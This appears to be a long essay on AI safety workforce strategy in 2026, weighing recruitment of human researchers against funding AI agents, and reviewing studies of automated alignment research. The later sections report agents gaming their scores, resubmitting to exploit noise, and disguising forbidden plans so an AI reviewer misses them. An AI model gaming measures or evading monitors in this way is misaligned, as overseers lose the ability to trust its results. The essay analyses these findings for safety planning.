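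Equal multiples of task length don't represent equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lee gives time horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, so models moved through this easier range in less than two years. Some of the growth that forecasters extrapolate from that period was easier to achieve than it looked. Above 30 minutes, the relationship between task length and difficulty is more regular, so Africa's starting point of 14.5 hours avoids part of this problem.

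A more serious limit is that the time horizon mostly measures the first of Africa's categories. METR's original tasks were self-contained and easy to score, they involved no coordination with other people or AI systems, and mistakes rarely had lasting consequences. A longer horizon on such tasks is weak evidence about when AI will choose good questions. Automating specified tasks would still change research a great deal, so Witkin goes too far in arguing, in *Against the METR graph*, that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

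### Whether AI can learn research judgement

METR's newer tests measure judgement more directly, and the results so far support Africa's argument. Models failed to design a useful evaluation and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. Scoring arguments is close to the conceptual work in alignment, where nobody can check who is right by running a program.

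Models had trouble choosing ideas even where software could measure the results exactly. METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to improve the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The best two were GPT-5.5, which made training about 1% faster, and Opus 4.8, which made it about 1.5% faster. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that a 1% improvement takes people about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, though METR considers this estimate very uncertain. Human contributors had spent most of their time on ideas that failed. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the models' ideas were usable in principle, but that many weren't very original. The models started from a version that people had already improved many times, so the easy gains were gone. Newer models may do better.

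These results describe what AI could do in 2026 and don't show that judgement is beyond it. Africa admits that research taste might be just reasoning and search. A model could work through many alternatives and choose the same experiment that a senior researcher seems to pick by intuition. If so, AI's judgement could improve abruptly, as other language abilities have. He also thinks new ways to verify claims about alignment could turn formalisation into ordinary technical work. One person he cites suggested that people might have no better ideas than AI by the end of 2026, which he called highly speculative.

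Resolution accepts the same point, arguing that anyone who believes AGI is possible must also believe that machines can acquire the tacit knowledge researchers now get from long experience and close mentorship. It doesn't think models match the best human researchers yet, but it plans to record its experts' judgements as data for improving the models. Its researchers would then be helping to automate the skill it hired them for. That could still be a good use of their time, since the aim is to make AI safe and a shortage of judgement is one of the obstacles. Experiments from April 2026 onwards tested more directly whether AI agents do better when people choose their research directions.

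How long judgement stays scarce matters more for newcomers than for experienced people. In the two-task model, a senior with good judgement makes 80 findings a year from the day she starts. If AI learns to judge well after 18 months, she has made 120 by then. A newcomer who needs three years to develop the same judgement has made none by that point, but can make 560 if judgement stays scarce for ten years. Africa's argument therefore strongly supports freeing existing researchers from routine work, but gives weaker support for training new ones to replace them.

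It also leaves open where the next experienced researchers would come from. Resolution hopes to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, but doesn't currently plan to hire people who need much mentorship. It acknowledges that this may reduce opportunities for early-career researchers, which it would regret because new ideas become more valuable when AI can pursue them, and healthy sciences have usually drawn such ideas from exchanges between generations. It has asked for suggestions on how the field could create posts for younger researchers with their own research agendas.

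## Spring 2026: the case for continuing to recruit

Around the time Africa advised the field to stop paying people to implement other people's ideas, Asya Bergal argued that it should put more of its able people into recruiting. Bergal works on field-building, which she calls capacity-building, at Coefficient Giving. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), she considered the people whom larger safety organisations, such as Apollo Research, METR, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic's safety teams, would drop first if their budgets shrank. She thought many of these people could found or help start a field-building organisation, and would do more good there.

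Her team has 11 staff, a third of Coefficient Giving's capacity for AI grants. It gave away more than $150 million in 2025, about as much as the funder's separate technical safety team. She has an obvious interest in thinking field-building valuable, but she also chose to work on it. In 2021 she split her time between technical and field-building grants, then moved to field-building because it seemed several times more useful. She thinks technical grants have become much more promising since then.

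### The multiplier argument with less time left

Bergal's basic argument is that someone who persuades an equally talented friend to join the field for life nearly doubles their own contribution and gives up only a little time. The argument depends on how long careers in AI safety will last.

Suppose that persuading the friend takes half a year of full-time effort, and that the friend then needs a year to become useful. If people can contribute for *Y* more years, the two of them together work for

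(*Y* − 0.5) + (*Y* − 1.5) = 2*Y* − 2

years, whereas the recruiter alone would have worked for *Y*. With 20 years left, recruiting produces 38 years of work instead of 20. With three years left it produces four instead of three, and with two it gains nothing. The argument therefore holds for fairly short timelines, but the advantage becomes small and disappears if the recruiter needs several attempts. Bergal worries less about timelines because she has seen many recruits do useful work within a year.

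She admits she has no rigorous way to compare recruiting with direct work. She put her claim to Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research. He didn't know how many of these hires could start such an organisation, but thought those who could should seriously consider it. His colleague Greenblatt agreed that the field does too little recruiting. He stressed that researchers should spend more of their own time on it, which would also keep recruiters close to the research.

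### What the 2023 survey shows about future recruits

Bergal's main evidence that recruiting works is a survey her team ran in 2023. The 329 respondents worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, and included staff of AI companies and safety organisations. The team asked them to list, without prompting, the four most important influences on their careers. Sixty percent named a programme or organisation that the team funded.

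| Influence | Respondents who named it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| The writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early author on AI risk | 37 | 11% |
| Redwood Research's training bootcamps | 7 | 2% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |

Bergal cautions that her team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through field-building organisations. Respondents also knew that a funder was asking, which may have made them think of its grantees. Their answers mostly reflect what happened between 2020 and 2022, so she warns against using them to judge the same programmes today.

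The survey is also limited because it covers mainly people who had already joined the field or come close. A programme that changed the careers of 10 participants out of 20 would get as many mentions as one that changed 10 out of 1,000. The survey therefore can't show what it costs to gain a recruit.

Several programmes can also claim credit for the same person. Neel Nanda, a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, had expected to go into finance. He told Bergal about a summer camp, a student group at Cambridge, a call with 80,000 Hours and three internships. Any of these might have been essential, but a funder who credited each with his whole career would count him six times.

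The results still give some support for recruiting people who will arrive after AI has taken over much of the research. They concern career choices, and a programme can change what people work on whether or not AI runs the experiments. The most common influences introduced people to AI risk, after which they could choose any kind of work. Few respondents named research training, though MATS was still very new. Similarly, Bergal's suggestions for new projects in 2026 include retreats where students meet professionals, workshops for policymakers and journalists, and events for mid-career people, but no research fellowship.

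However, introducing students to a subject is usually the slowest way to gain a worker. A student who joins a university group in 2027 may not have the years that someone who joined in 2021 had to find a role before AI could do much research. The influence that respondents named most often is therefore also one of those that short timelines would weaken most.

Recruiting can also do harm. One commenter on Bergal's post said that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew, loosely speaking, out of earlier efforts to interest people in existential risk. The commenter argued that if those efforts are blamed for the companies, they have probably done more harm than good. Bergal replied that they should then also be credited with the movement that worries about these risks, and that without them the world would face the same dangers less prepared. Her case is stronger for future recruiting, because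 so much money now goes into AI that a few more recruits can hardly speed it up. A commenter from MATS reported that its alumni hold eight safety jobs for every job making AI more capable.

### Recruits as insurance

Even a funder who expects automation soon has a reason to keep recruiting, because timelines are uncertain. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, described three possibilities on its podcast on 7 May 2026. AI companies may build an automated AI researcher within a couple of years, as many of their staff expect. Bottlenecks may delay it until the early 2030s. Or current methods may stop producing gains, and progress may stall for decades. New recruits would have time to be useful in the last two cases.

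A funder could suspend training for two years and restart if automation hasn't arrived, but this would leave the field smaller. If the field would otherwise have grown by 20% a year and stays the same size during the pause, it will be 31% smaller in every later year than it would have been, since 1/1.2² is about 0.69. The loss would probably be larger, because programmes would lose their staff and mentors would find other things to do. At its 2025 rate of spending, Bergal's team would save about $300 million by pausing, so continuing to recruit means spending that sum to avoid a shortage of people if progress is slow.

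Unlike most insurance, which protects against a bad outcome, recruiting helps most if AI develops slowly, when everyone has more time to make it safe. Anyone who thinks the fast scenario is the most dangerous should value a year of work in that scenario more highly, and should want some of the money for this insurance to go to people who can help immediately.

Todd points out that most people can do more later in their careers. He guesses that someone who has spent ten years rising through government might be 10 or even 100 times as able to help as a new graduate. If the multiple is ten, waiting is the better choice when the chance of still being in time is more than 10%. This comparison makes waiting look better than it is, because most people who enter government don't become influential. As a compromise, Todd recommends that young people plan for a date somewhat later than the earliest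 plausible one and that established professionals concentrate on the short scenario.

### Work that would still need people

Even if automation arrives soon, people may have to direct AI researchers and check their work. Todd already sees this among software engineers, who each supervise several AI agents and can't review code as fast as the agents write it, so the ability to review has become more valuable. He also reports that METR had about 30 promising projects but enough staff for only one or two in the next quarter.

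METR's shortage is weaker evidence for recruiting than it seems. METR already had the ideas but lacked people to carry them out, and AI should relieve that kind of shortage first. METR does have a special reason to keep people involved, since its projects measure how capable AI is and a misaligned model might distort the results. That is a reason to have a few trusted people check the measurements, but it doesn't require enough staff to run 30 projects by hand.

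It is also unclear whether newcomers could do the directing and checking. A commenter on Bergal's post guessed that half the people who start studying AI safety seriously in the next year will always lag behind the best AI at research, and would therefore already spend less on the earliest stages of recruitment. Another replied that newcomers use the same AI models to learn faster and don't need five years of experience. The first commenter agreed about the five years but expected AI agents to take over the managing of other agents too, unless the human manager understood the field reasonably well. Neither offered evidence. Their disagreement suggests that a programme should measure how quickly its participants improve with AI help, which matters more for its value than how much they know when they finish.

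Much safety work isn't research. The commenter who defended recruitment thought people in AI safety do most of their good by helping others understand the risks and what could reduce them, some of it through tools that help countries and companies coordinate, and very little through research. This claim goes well beyond what anyone has measured, but the sceptic conceded that the worry about lagging behind AI applies much less to policy and communications. The sceptic still worried that mentors gain little from newcomers who can't contribute to research, and so give them fewer opportunities.

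80,000 Hours also recommends work outside research. Todd, like Zurek, reports a shortage of operations staff, and says organisations also need people in communications and policy. But an AI that can run a research project can probably also keep accounts and draft press releases. Human staff should stay useful longest in work that depends on personal trust or legal authority, such as an official persuading a minister to act.

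Relationships like these take years to build, which is a reason to start early. In an interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, Cotra discussed the companies' plan to redirect AI labour towards safety once AI begins to automate AI research. She advised people to focus until then on things that inherently take a long time. By that standard, a future policy adviser is a better candidate for early recruitment than someone who will run experiments.

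People who understand the problem can also move to whatever work becomes short of people. Todd's example is Jess Whittlestone, who studied philosophy at Oxford and wanted to stay in the subject, but went into evidence-based policy, then AI ethics, and later led the AI policy team at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Her general ability and interest remained useful, though a funder who had trained her for one particular job would have picked the wrong one.

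Moves like hers took years, and automation may leave much less time. In Todd's illustration, AI starts by doing 0.5% of a job and its share grows eightfold each year, reaching 4% after one year and 32% after two. In the third year, AI can do practically everything. Someone who trained for the job when AI did 4% of it would have about two years before having to move again. Flexibility therefore most helps people who can learn a new role within months and who have friends and colleagues in several parts of the field. It helps little if AI becomes good at all the roles at once.

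### Entering the field in three months

Todd thinks that people can move quickly and that many have made dramatic career changes within months. They start with a short period of reading, often alongside a BlueDot course, to learn about the main risks, organisations and views on timelines. They then choose a broad kind of work and ask people who do it how someone with their skills could help. Todd suggests also asking what to do in the next three months to become the best possible candidate for a particular job. After that, they apply widely for jobs and fellowships and use spare time to produce a piece of real work to show employers.

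This is sensible advice, but three months is optimistic. It may be enough to become a credible candidate, but getting hired can take longer. One of the experienced professionals described earlier spent eight months in a single hiring process. Todd acknowledges that many of the jobs are very competitive, and he advises people who get no offers to spend a year or two learning a useful skill elsewhere, such as in a start-up or in government. Anyone who has to take this route is again relying on automation being slow, because their training will take years.

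The host, Zershaaneh Qureshi, asked what Todd would tell listeners who expected the world to change too fast for anyone to prevent disaster and would rather enjoy the time they had left. Todd answered that people should accept what they can't change, but can still make a good outcome significantly more likely. He added that he feels less stressed when he does his part. This is a fair answer to despair, but it doesn't show that a particular newcomer will be ready in time.

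His more practical suggestion for people who can't change careers soon was to give money or help build public support for a pause in AI development. Neither requires much training. If AI began to improve itself rapidly, he would want a pause, even if only for a year or two, and he doubts companies would stop voluntarily.

### What AI safety leaders would fund

In February 2026, before the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering for leaders in work on existential risk, attendees answered a survey about how the field should spend its money. Of these, 59 agreed to make their answers public. Their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, and the middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036. Only 22% gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2030.

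These dates may overstate how much time new recruits have, because the survey defined AGI as AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. One respondent would have given dates one to three years earlier for jobs done on a computer, and AI may take over much safety research before it can do all computer-based jobs. The respondents also answered nine months before METR's report of November 2026, which led several forecasters to move their dates earlier.

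Respondents rated possible uses of resources from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more).

| Problem | Average rating |
|---|---|
| People using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent dictatorship | +0.78 |
| Making the future go better if humanity survives | +0.51 |
| Misaligned AI seizing power | −0.14 |

Most of the lean against spending on misaligned AI came from respondents who expected AGI after 2032. In a separate question, respondents could name up to three areas that most deserved significantly more resources. They most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, and campaigns aimed at companies. Technical safety research came tenth out of 14, chosen by 15%. This suggests that these leaders would rather expand work with governments, companies and the public. Because each person could choose at most three areas, it doesn't show that those who left out technical research wanted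 to cut it.

In their memos for the summit, attendees broadly agreed that the field was short of talented people, not money. This supports recruiting, but one respondent thought it much more important to attract experienced people who could start organisations than to train more juniors. The same respondent complained that most fellowships serve as internship programmes for AI companies. Attendees disagreed about whether automating alignment research was a real strategy or only a hope.

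The choice of respondents affects all these results. People who expect AGI late, or who don't consider it dangerous, rarely become leaders in this field. By contrast, half of the 2,778 researchers in the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI gave dates from about 2045 to beyond 2120 for a 50% chance of full automation, though full automation is a more demanding standard than AGI.

One critic guessed that the summit's guests represented about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. The critic also objected that the organisers had promoted memos about human takeovers, the problem that then got the highest rating. An organiser replied that many guests had probably answered before reading the memos. The critic also pointed out that some people may have imagined dividing a fixed budget and others a growing one. A slightly negative average is therefore hard to interpret. The survey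 is useful evidence of what one influential group wanted, but much weaker evidence of the field's needs.

### People or computing power

Money that trains people could instead pay for AI systems that do research. Some of it already pays for computing. MATS gives each fellow $13,000 a month, of which $8,000 is for computing. For ten fellows over three months, that would be $240,000 of $390,000.

*There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, by a member of Apollo Research, goes much further. It argues that timelines may be so short that funders should spend between $1 billion and $50 billion a year on safety over the next two or three years. Recruiting and higher salaries can't absorb that much money so quickly, but AI labour might. Suitable projects would include training systems to monitor AI agents and using AI to search other models for dangerous behaviour.

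Each project would begin with a small grant. The funder and the research team would agree in advance on a measure of safety, such as the number of seriously misaligned features that AI finds in a model and a human expert confirms. If spending more on AI labour improved the measure, the team would get progressively larger grants. In the proposal's example, spending on computing rises from $3 million to $100 million, while spending on staff and overheads rises only from $2 million to $8 million.

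A calculation with invented costs shows how much this plan depends on cheap checking. Suppose AI produces a research finding for $2,000 and an hour of staff time costs $100. For simplicity, assume all the money for staff and overheads pays for judging and checking findings.

| Grant | Computing | Staff and overheads | Findings AI can produce | Staff hours available per finding | Findings checked if each takes 10 hours |
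|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $3 million | $2 million | 1,500 | 13.3 | 1,500 |
| $14 million | $10 million | $4 million | 5,000 | 8 | 4,000 |
| $108 million | $100 million | $8 million | 50,000 | 1.6 | 8,000 |

With the smallest grant, the staff can check every finding, so extra money should go to computing. With the largest, they can check only 8,000 of the 50,000 findings, and $84 million of the computing goes to findings that nobody checks. Splitting the same $108 million into $72 million for computing and $36 million for staff time would produce 36,000 checked findings. The staff budget would then pay for about 180 full-time people, compared with 40 in the original plan.

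If checking takes only one hour per finding, however, the 40 people can handle all 50,000 findings, and hiring more would add nothing. The plan's large spending on computing could therefore create many jobs or very few, depending on how long each finding takes to check. That time also matters more than the price of AI labour. If the price halved, the 40 people could still check only 8,000 findings at ten hours each.

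According to the proposal, a team might improve its chosen measure without making AI any safer, in which case the project should stop. Noticing this again requires people who understand the research. The proposal also describes current models as poor at coming up with good ideas for alignment research, so people would still have to supply many of the questions. Its confident claims about monitoring deserve some caution because Apollo is building a product around that research.

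Commenters asked whether people and computing compete for money. One noted that $100 million is a substantial share of all funding for reducing AI risk, so a grant of that size ought to solve a substantial share of the problem. Another thought funders could afford such grants without cutting anything else. A commenter on Bergal's post expected much more money soon from donors connected with Anthropic, which would leave the field short of good projects and people to run them. In that case funders could pay for both people and computing, and the value of training someone would depend on whether that person could put some of the new money to good use.

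Timing is another reason to spend on people first. A funder can buy computing power at short notice, and will get more research from each dollar as the models improve. Training a person to direct or check that research takes months at best. A funder who expects to buy a lot of AI labour in 2028 therefore has reason to train people in 2027 to supervise it, and can postpone much of the spending on computing until they are ready.

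## April to November 2026: experiments in which AI agents did alignment research

The choice between people and computing power depends on how much alignment research AI agents can do with that computing power. In March 2026, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that reduces safety failures in language models with minimal human intervention. A month later, Anthropic published a study that compared agents with people on an open research problem. It called the agents automated alignment researchers because they propose, run and report alignment experiments with little or no human help.

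### A weak model teaching a stronger one

People may one day have to supervise AI that is smarter than they are. Researchers can study a small version of this problem by having a weak language model teach a stronger one. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had a weak model judge which of two chat replies people would prefer, then trained a stronger model on those judgements. Some of the judgements are wrong, so researchers need a training method that lets the stronger model do better than the weak one.

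They scored each method by the share of the possible improvement that it achieved:

(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

The ceiling is what the student would score after learning from correct answers. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a method that gets the student to 75% closes 15 points of the 20-point gap, so it scores 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison is uneven in the agents' favour, because the two people only adjusted existing methods and, at eight hours a day, would have worked 112 hours between them, while the agents worked 800. Even so, the gap seems too large for longer hours alone to explain.

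People helped the agents by giving each one a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as examining the student model's internal workings or giving some training examples more weight. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still scored almost three times as high as the human researchers, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). More detailed guidance made the agents perform worse. A fixed sequence of steps kept them from running small preliminary tests, and many specific ideas that Claude had written in advance sounded good but didn't work.

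The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On maths questions, one agent found that the most common answer was usually correct, so it had the student choose that answer and ignore the teacher. On coding questions, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. Agents could also change a single answer, resubmit, and learn from the new score whether the change was right. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks. They disqualified the entries they caught and found that limiting the number of submissions helped only if the limit was extremely tight.

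The best method transferred fairly well to new subjects, scoring 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, which was double the best human method's score. Another successful method scored 0.75 on maths but made coding worse. A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, gave an improvement too small to distinguish from noise. Wen and colleagues identify the method tested as one that had scored 0.78, although Anthropic's post describes it as the agents' most effective. The trial is therefore only weak evidence about the method that scored 0.97.

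Anthropic suggested that many cheap attempts might make up for an agent's lack of research taste, and that evaluation could become the bottleneck in alignment research. Africa had argued a month earlier that people who set good directions would become more valuable. An experiment in which vague directions helped and detailed ones hurt gave some support to both views.

### Ten failures and 48 hours

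In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested agents on ten problems instead of one, each a kind of misbehaviour for which public tests already existed. The team preferred measurable problems partly for safety, because flawed human judgement can let an agent's errors pass unnoticed on tasks without a clear test, as *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues.

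For each failure, four AI agents first wrote a survey of published research. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel until their results stopped improving, for at most 48 hours. Each agent read the survey and the other agents' results, chose a method, and described it in a short paper before seeing any results from that method. Another AI model read the code and rejected forbidden shortcuts, such as using test questions or copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. Separate software scored the trained model and posted the result for all five agents to see.

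The score starts with the share of the gap to perfect performance that training closes on each test. Suppose a model scores 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 on three tests before training, and 0.7, 0.9 and 0.7 afterwards. It has closed 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25 of the three gaps. The overall score is their geometric mean,

(0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25)<sup>1/3</sup> ≈ 0.46.

If the model had stayed at 0.6 on the last test, its overall score would be zero, although the ordinary average of the three shares would still be 0.43. An agent therefore can't do well by improving the model's results on some tests and neglecting another.

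The agents made progress on every failure, but much more on some than others, as the best scores in the original version by Chen and colleagues show.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Games a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Under pressure, states something it knows to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
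| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that the given source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
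| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

An agent could reach a high score by finding quirks in the tests, so Chen and colleagues kept one extra test per failure hidden from the agents. The top method beat the original model on all ten hidden tests. The researchers also used Petri, a tool in which one AI model converses with another to provoke bad behaviour, and the agents' methods reduced almost every failure in those conversations too. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Those models were still small, but in week-long runs agents reduced all ten failures together in models with 32 and 72 billion parameters.

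In another trial, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 align an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. This resembles Leike's 2023 plan, in which each AI system would help to align its successor. Within about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, the agent brought the model to an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released version after Anthropic's full alignment training. But the 65% was the best of more than 50 attempts, measured on the same Petri audit whose score the agent was trying to raise, and there was no hidden test to confirm it. The early version had also already received some alignment training. The trial shows that such an agent can do useful work on a production model, but not how much of Anthropic's alignment training it could replace.

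### Experienced researchers against the agents

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people $150 an hour to propose methods. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to develop each idea. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, and the team implemented each one and scored it the same way as the agents' methods.

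The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat it. On three of the seven, the human ideas were easy to beat because none both scored above zero and passed a check that the model had kept its general abilities. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours on average.

An agent costs about $4 an hour in AI model fees. If the 6.4 hours are clock time for a team of five agents, the team passed the best human idea for about $128 plus the cost of computing. One researcher who used all eight hours cost $1,200.

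However, the agents could revise their ideas after every score, while people couldn't see how their idea performed and then improve it, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. Most first ideas in machine learning need adjustment, and a researcher would probably have done better with even a few more attempts.

The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it includes some luck. If 150 methods all truly closed 40% of the gap, and random variation in the scoring typically shifted a result by 5 percentage points, the highest score would be about 53%. The hidden tests show that the agents' gains weren't all luck, but not how much of their lead over people came from luck.

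*Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Anthropic's announcement of the study, reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, while people closed 20%. The human figure is probably an average over all submitted ideas, because a plot in the paper compares the agents' best methods with the average human idea. Such an average is a poor guide to what a funder would get from an excellent researcher. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers at leading AI companies might have had better ideas, given more time and stronger incentives.

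### Starting from a human idea

The next experiment comes closer to how a senior researcher would work with agents. On the same seven failures, Chen and colleagues ran 30 searches that each began with one of the human ideas and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. An agent given a human idea had to implement it faithfully and then improve it, but could abandon it if something else clearly worked better. The two groups reached similar scores. Giving each agent in a team of five a different human idea didn't help either.

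So on problems like these, a researcher who gives agents a good first idea adds little or nothing. The experiment had only about four runs of each kind per failure, so it could have missed a small benefit. But a small benefit would hardly justify paying $1,200 for an idea when an agent can find a comparable one for a few dollars.

Chen and colleagues point out that human research could still have contributed to the result, because both groups read the same survey of published work. When they removed the survey from a run on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, though they did only one run of each kind. Nearly all the methods for sycophancy also built on an approach from a 2023 paper. The agents were good at choosing and combining what people had already discovered, a skill that would be less useful in a subject with little published research.

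The human ideas may also have been too similar to the agents' own. An AI judge rated the human ideas slightly less novel than the agents' winning methods on both failures where Chen and colleagues made this comparison. When the researchers required more novelty, the agents produced methods that the judge rated far more novel and that scored at least as well on the tests. In the Petri conversations, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

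The April study found that different starting points helped a great deal. The August result may differ because the August agents used a newer model and had a survey to read, which may have given them enough variety without human help. It may also differ because the April directions were vague, while the August ones were specific. Nobody has yet tested these explanations against each other.

In both studies, people had already done most of what this debate calls research judgement. They had chosen the questions, made them precise enough to measure, and decided which results would count as success. The August experiment tested whether people are still needed to propose a method after that, and often they aren't.

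### The human work behind the scores

Before accepting a test, someone read about 25 of its questions and 25 model responses, according to Chen and colleagues' appendix on their procedure. For a failure with four tests, that is about 200 items. The team also had to find models that misbehaved often enough to leave room for improvement, and exclude cases in which a low score might show only that a model lacked the necessary ability.

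The number of tests mattered as much as their quality. Methods that agents developed on a single test did not generalise. Agents of the same kind, with the same budget, therefore produced useful or useless methods depending on what people had asked them to improve.

The check on general abilities could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points, because a method failed only if performance fell by a statistically significant amount. Every method passed, even though the models became worse at following precise instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. An AI company would care about a loss of that size. Chen and colleagues reported these losses, but someone who saw only the pass marks would not have known about them.

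By November they had retitled the paper *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The new title drops the word "reliably" and limits the claim to failures that people have already described and can measure. The first version described the methods as preserving general ability. The revision describes them as "largely preserving" it, and describes the human methods as "one-shot". The main figures stayed the same. These corrections are fair, and matter to anyone deciding whom to train, because the most dangerous failures may be ones that nobody has characterised yet. Chen and colleagues warn that agents have nothing to improve against when no test exists.

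Someone also has to notice when agents cheat. An AI monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods in the August study. In 26 cases, the agent had resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. In other cases, agents imitated the format of a test in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan so that the AI reviewer wouldn't recognize it. Only one flagged method reached the top three on its leaderboard, and Chen and colleagues didn't report any flagged method as a winner.

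The 2.4% they caught is a minimum. In *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, Arcadia Impact's alignment team describes a fairly successful run in which an agent spent some of its time gaming the measure of success. A researcher who knew the task well missed this, and the team found it only when it analysed the logs. Chen and colleagues also say that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and a more determined agent might be much harder to catch.

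### Research questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions that had no score to improve. These were the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was about how a model that makes predictions from tables of data could detect that new data differ from the data it was built for.

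Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI use, and a separate budget for chips. It had to write a paper good enough for the conference, and one of the original researchers would grade it. The agents did all the engineering. They read the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Beforehand, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

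The papers still scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The graders found the experiments poorly justified, the writing almost impossible to understand and the conclusions stronger than the evidence, but they did find a few minor results interesting.

The graders thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to the graders' own early approaches. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and dropped them when the tests failed. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, with 110 hours left, and wrote a paper arguing that no such method would work. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

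The agents also made poor use of criticism. Their own AI reviewer never accepted a draft in about 15 rounds and raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither started again with a new approach. Both finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent.

Chen and colleagues used the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the difference in results probably comes mainly from the tasks. When a task has a score, an agent can try 150 methods and keep the best, even if it never understands why the others failed. Without a score, it has to decide whether a failed experiment refutes an idea or was too weak to test it, and Kirgis's agents were bad at this.

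Two papers are very little evidence, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. One grader, Africa, had predicted in March that research judgement would be slow to automate. The original researchers had also spent months on their questions. But mild bias can't easily explain the rejections, because the faults were serious. A repeat of one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had mostly the same problems. The results may still become outdated quickly, because the team couldn't get access to Anthropic's strongest model for this kind of work.

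### What AI companies report about their own research

AI companies can observe far more research than any outside study could cover. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. Humans supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that can complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set priorities. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that more than half of successful agent tasks of four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene.

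Agents could save a lot of labour even with a share that high. If 12 of 20 six-hour tasks need an hour of help each, 12 hours of human time produce 120 hours' worth of work. The true saving is smaller, because people also spend time on tasks that fail and on checking those that seem to have succeeded. The saving is also worth less if only senior researchers can see where an agent has gone wrong, because the 12 hours then come from the people whose time is already scarcest.

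Both companies chose their own definitions and sell the models they are measuring. Neither figure separates safety research from work that makes AI more capable, or measurable tasks from open-ended ones. Outsiders also can't easily check individual claims. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had saved researchers several weeks by helping to train a smaller model, but Sol's 81-page safety document doesn't mention this. The figures are good evidence that the use of AI in research is growing fast, but much weaker evidence about whether a new safety researcher would still have something to do.

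### Running experiments, proposing methods and designing tests

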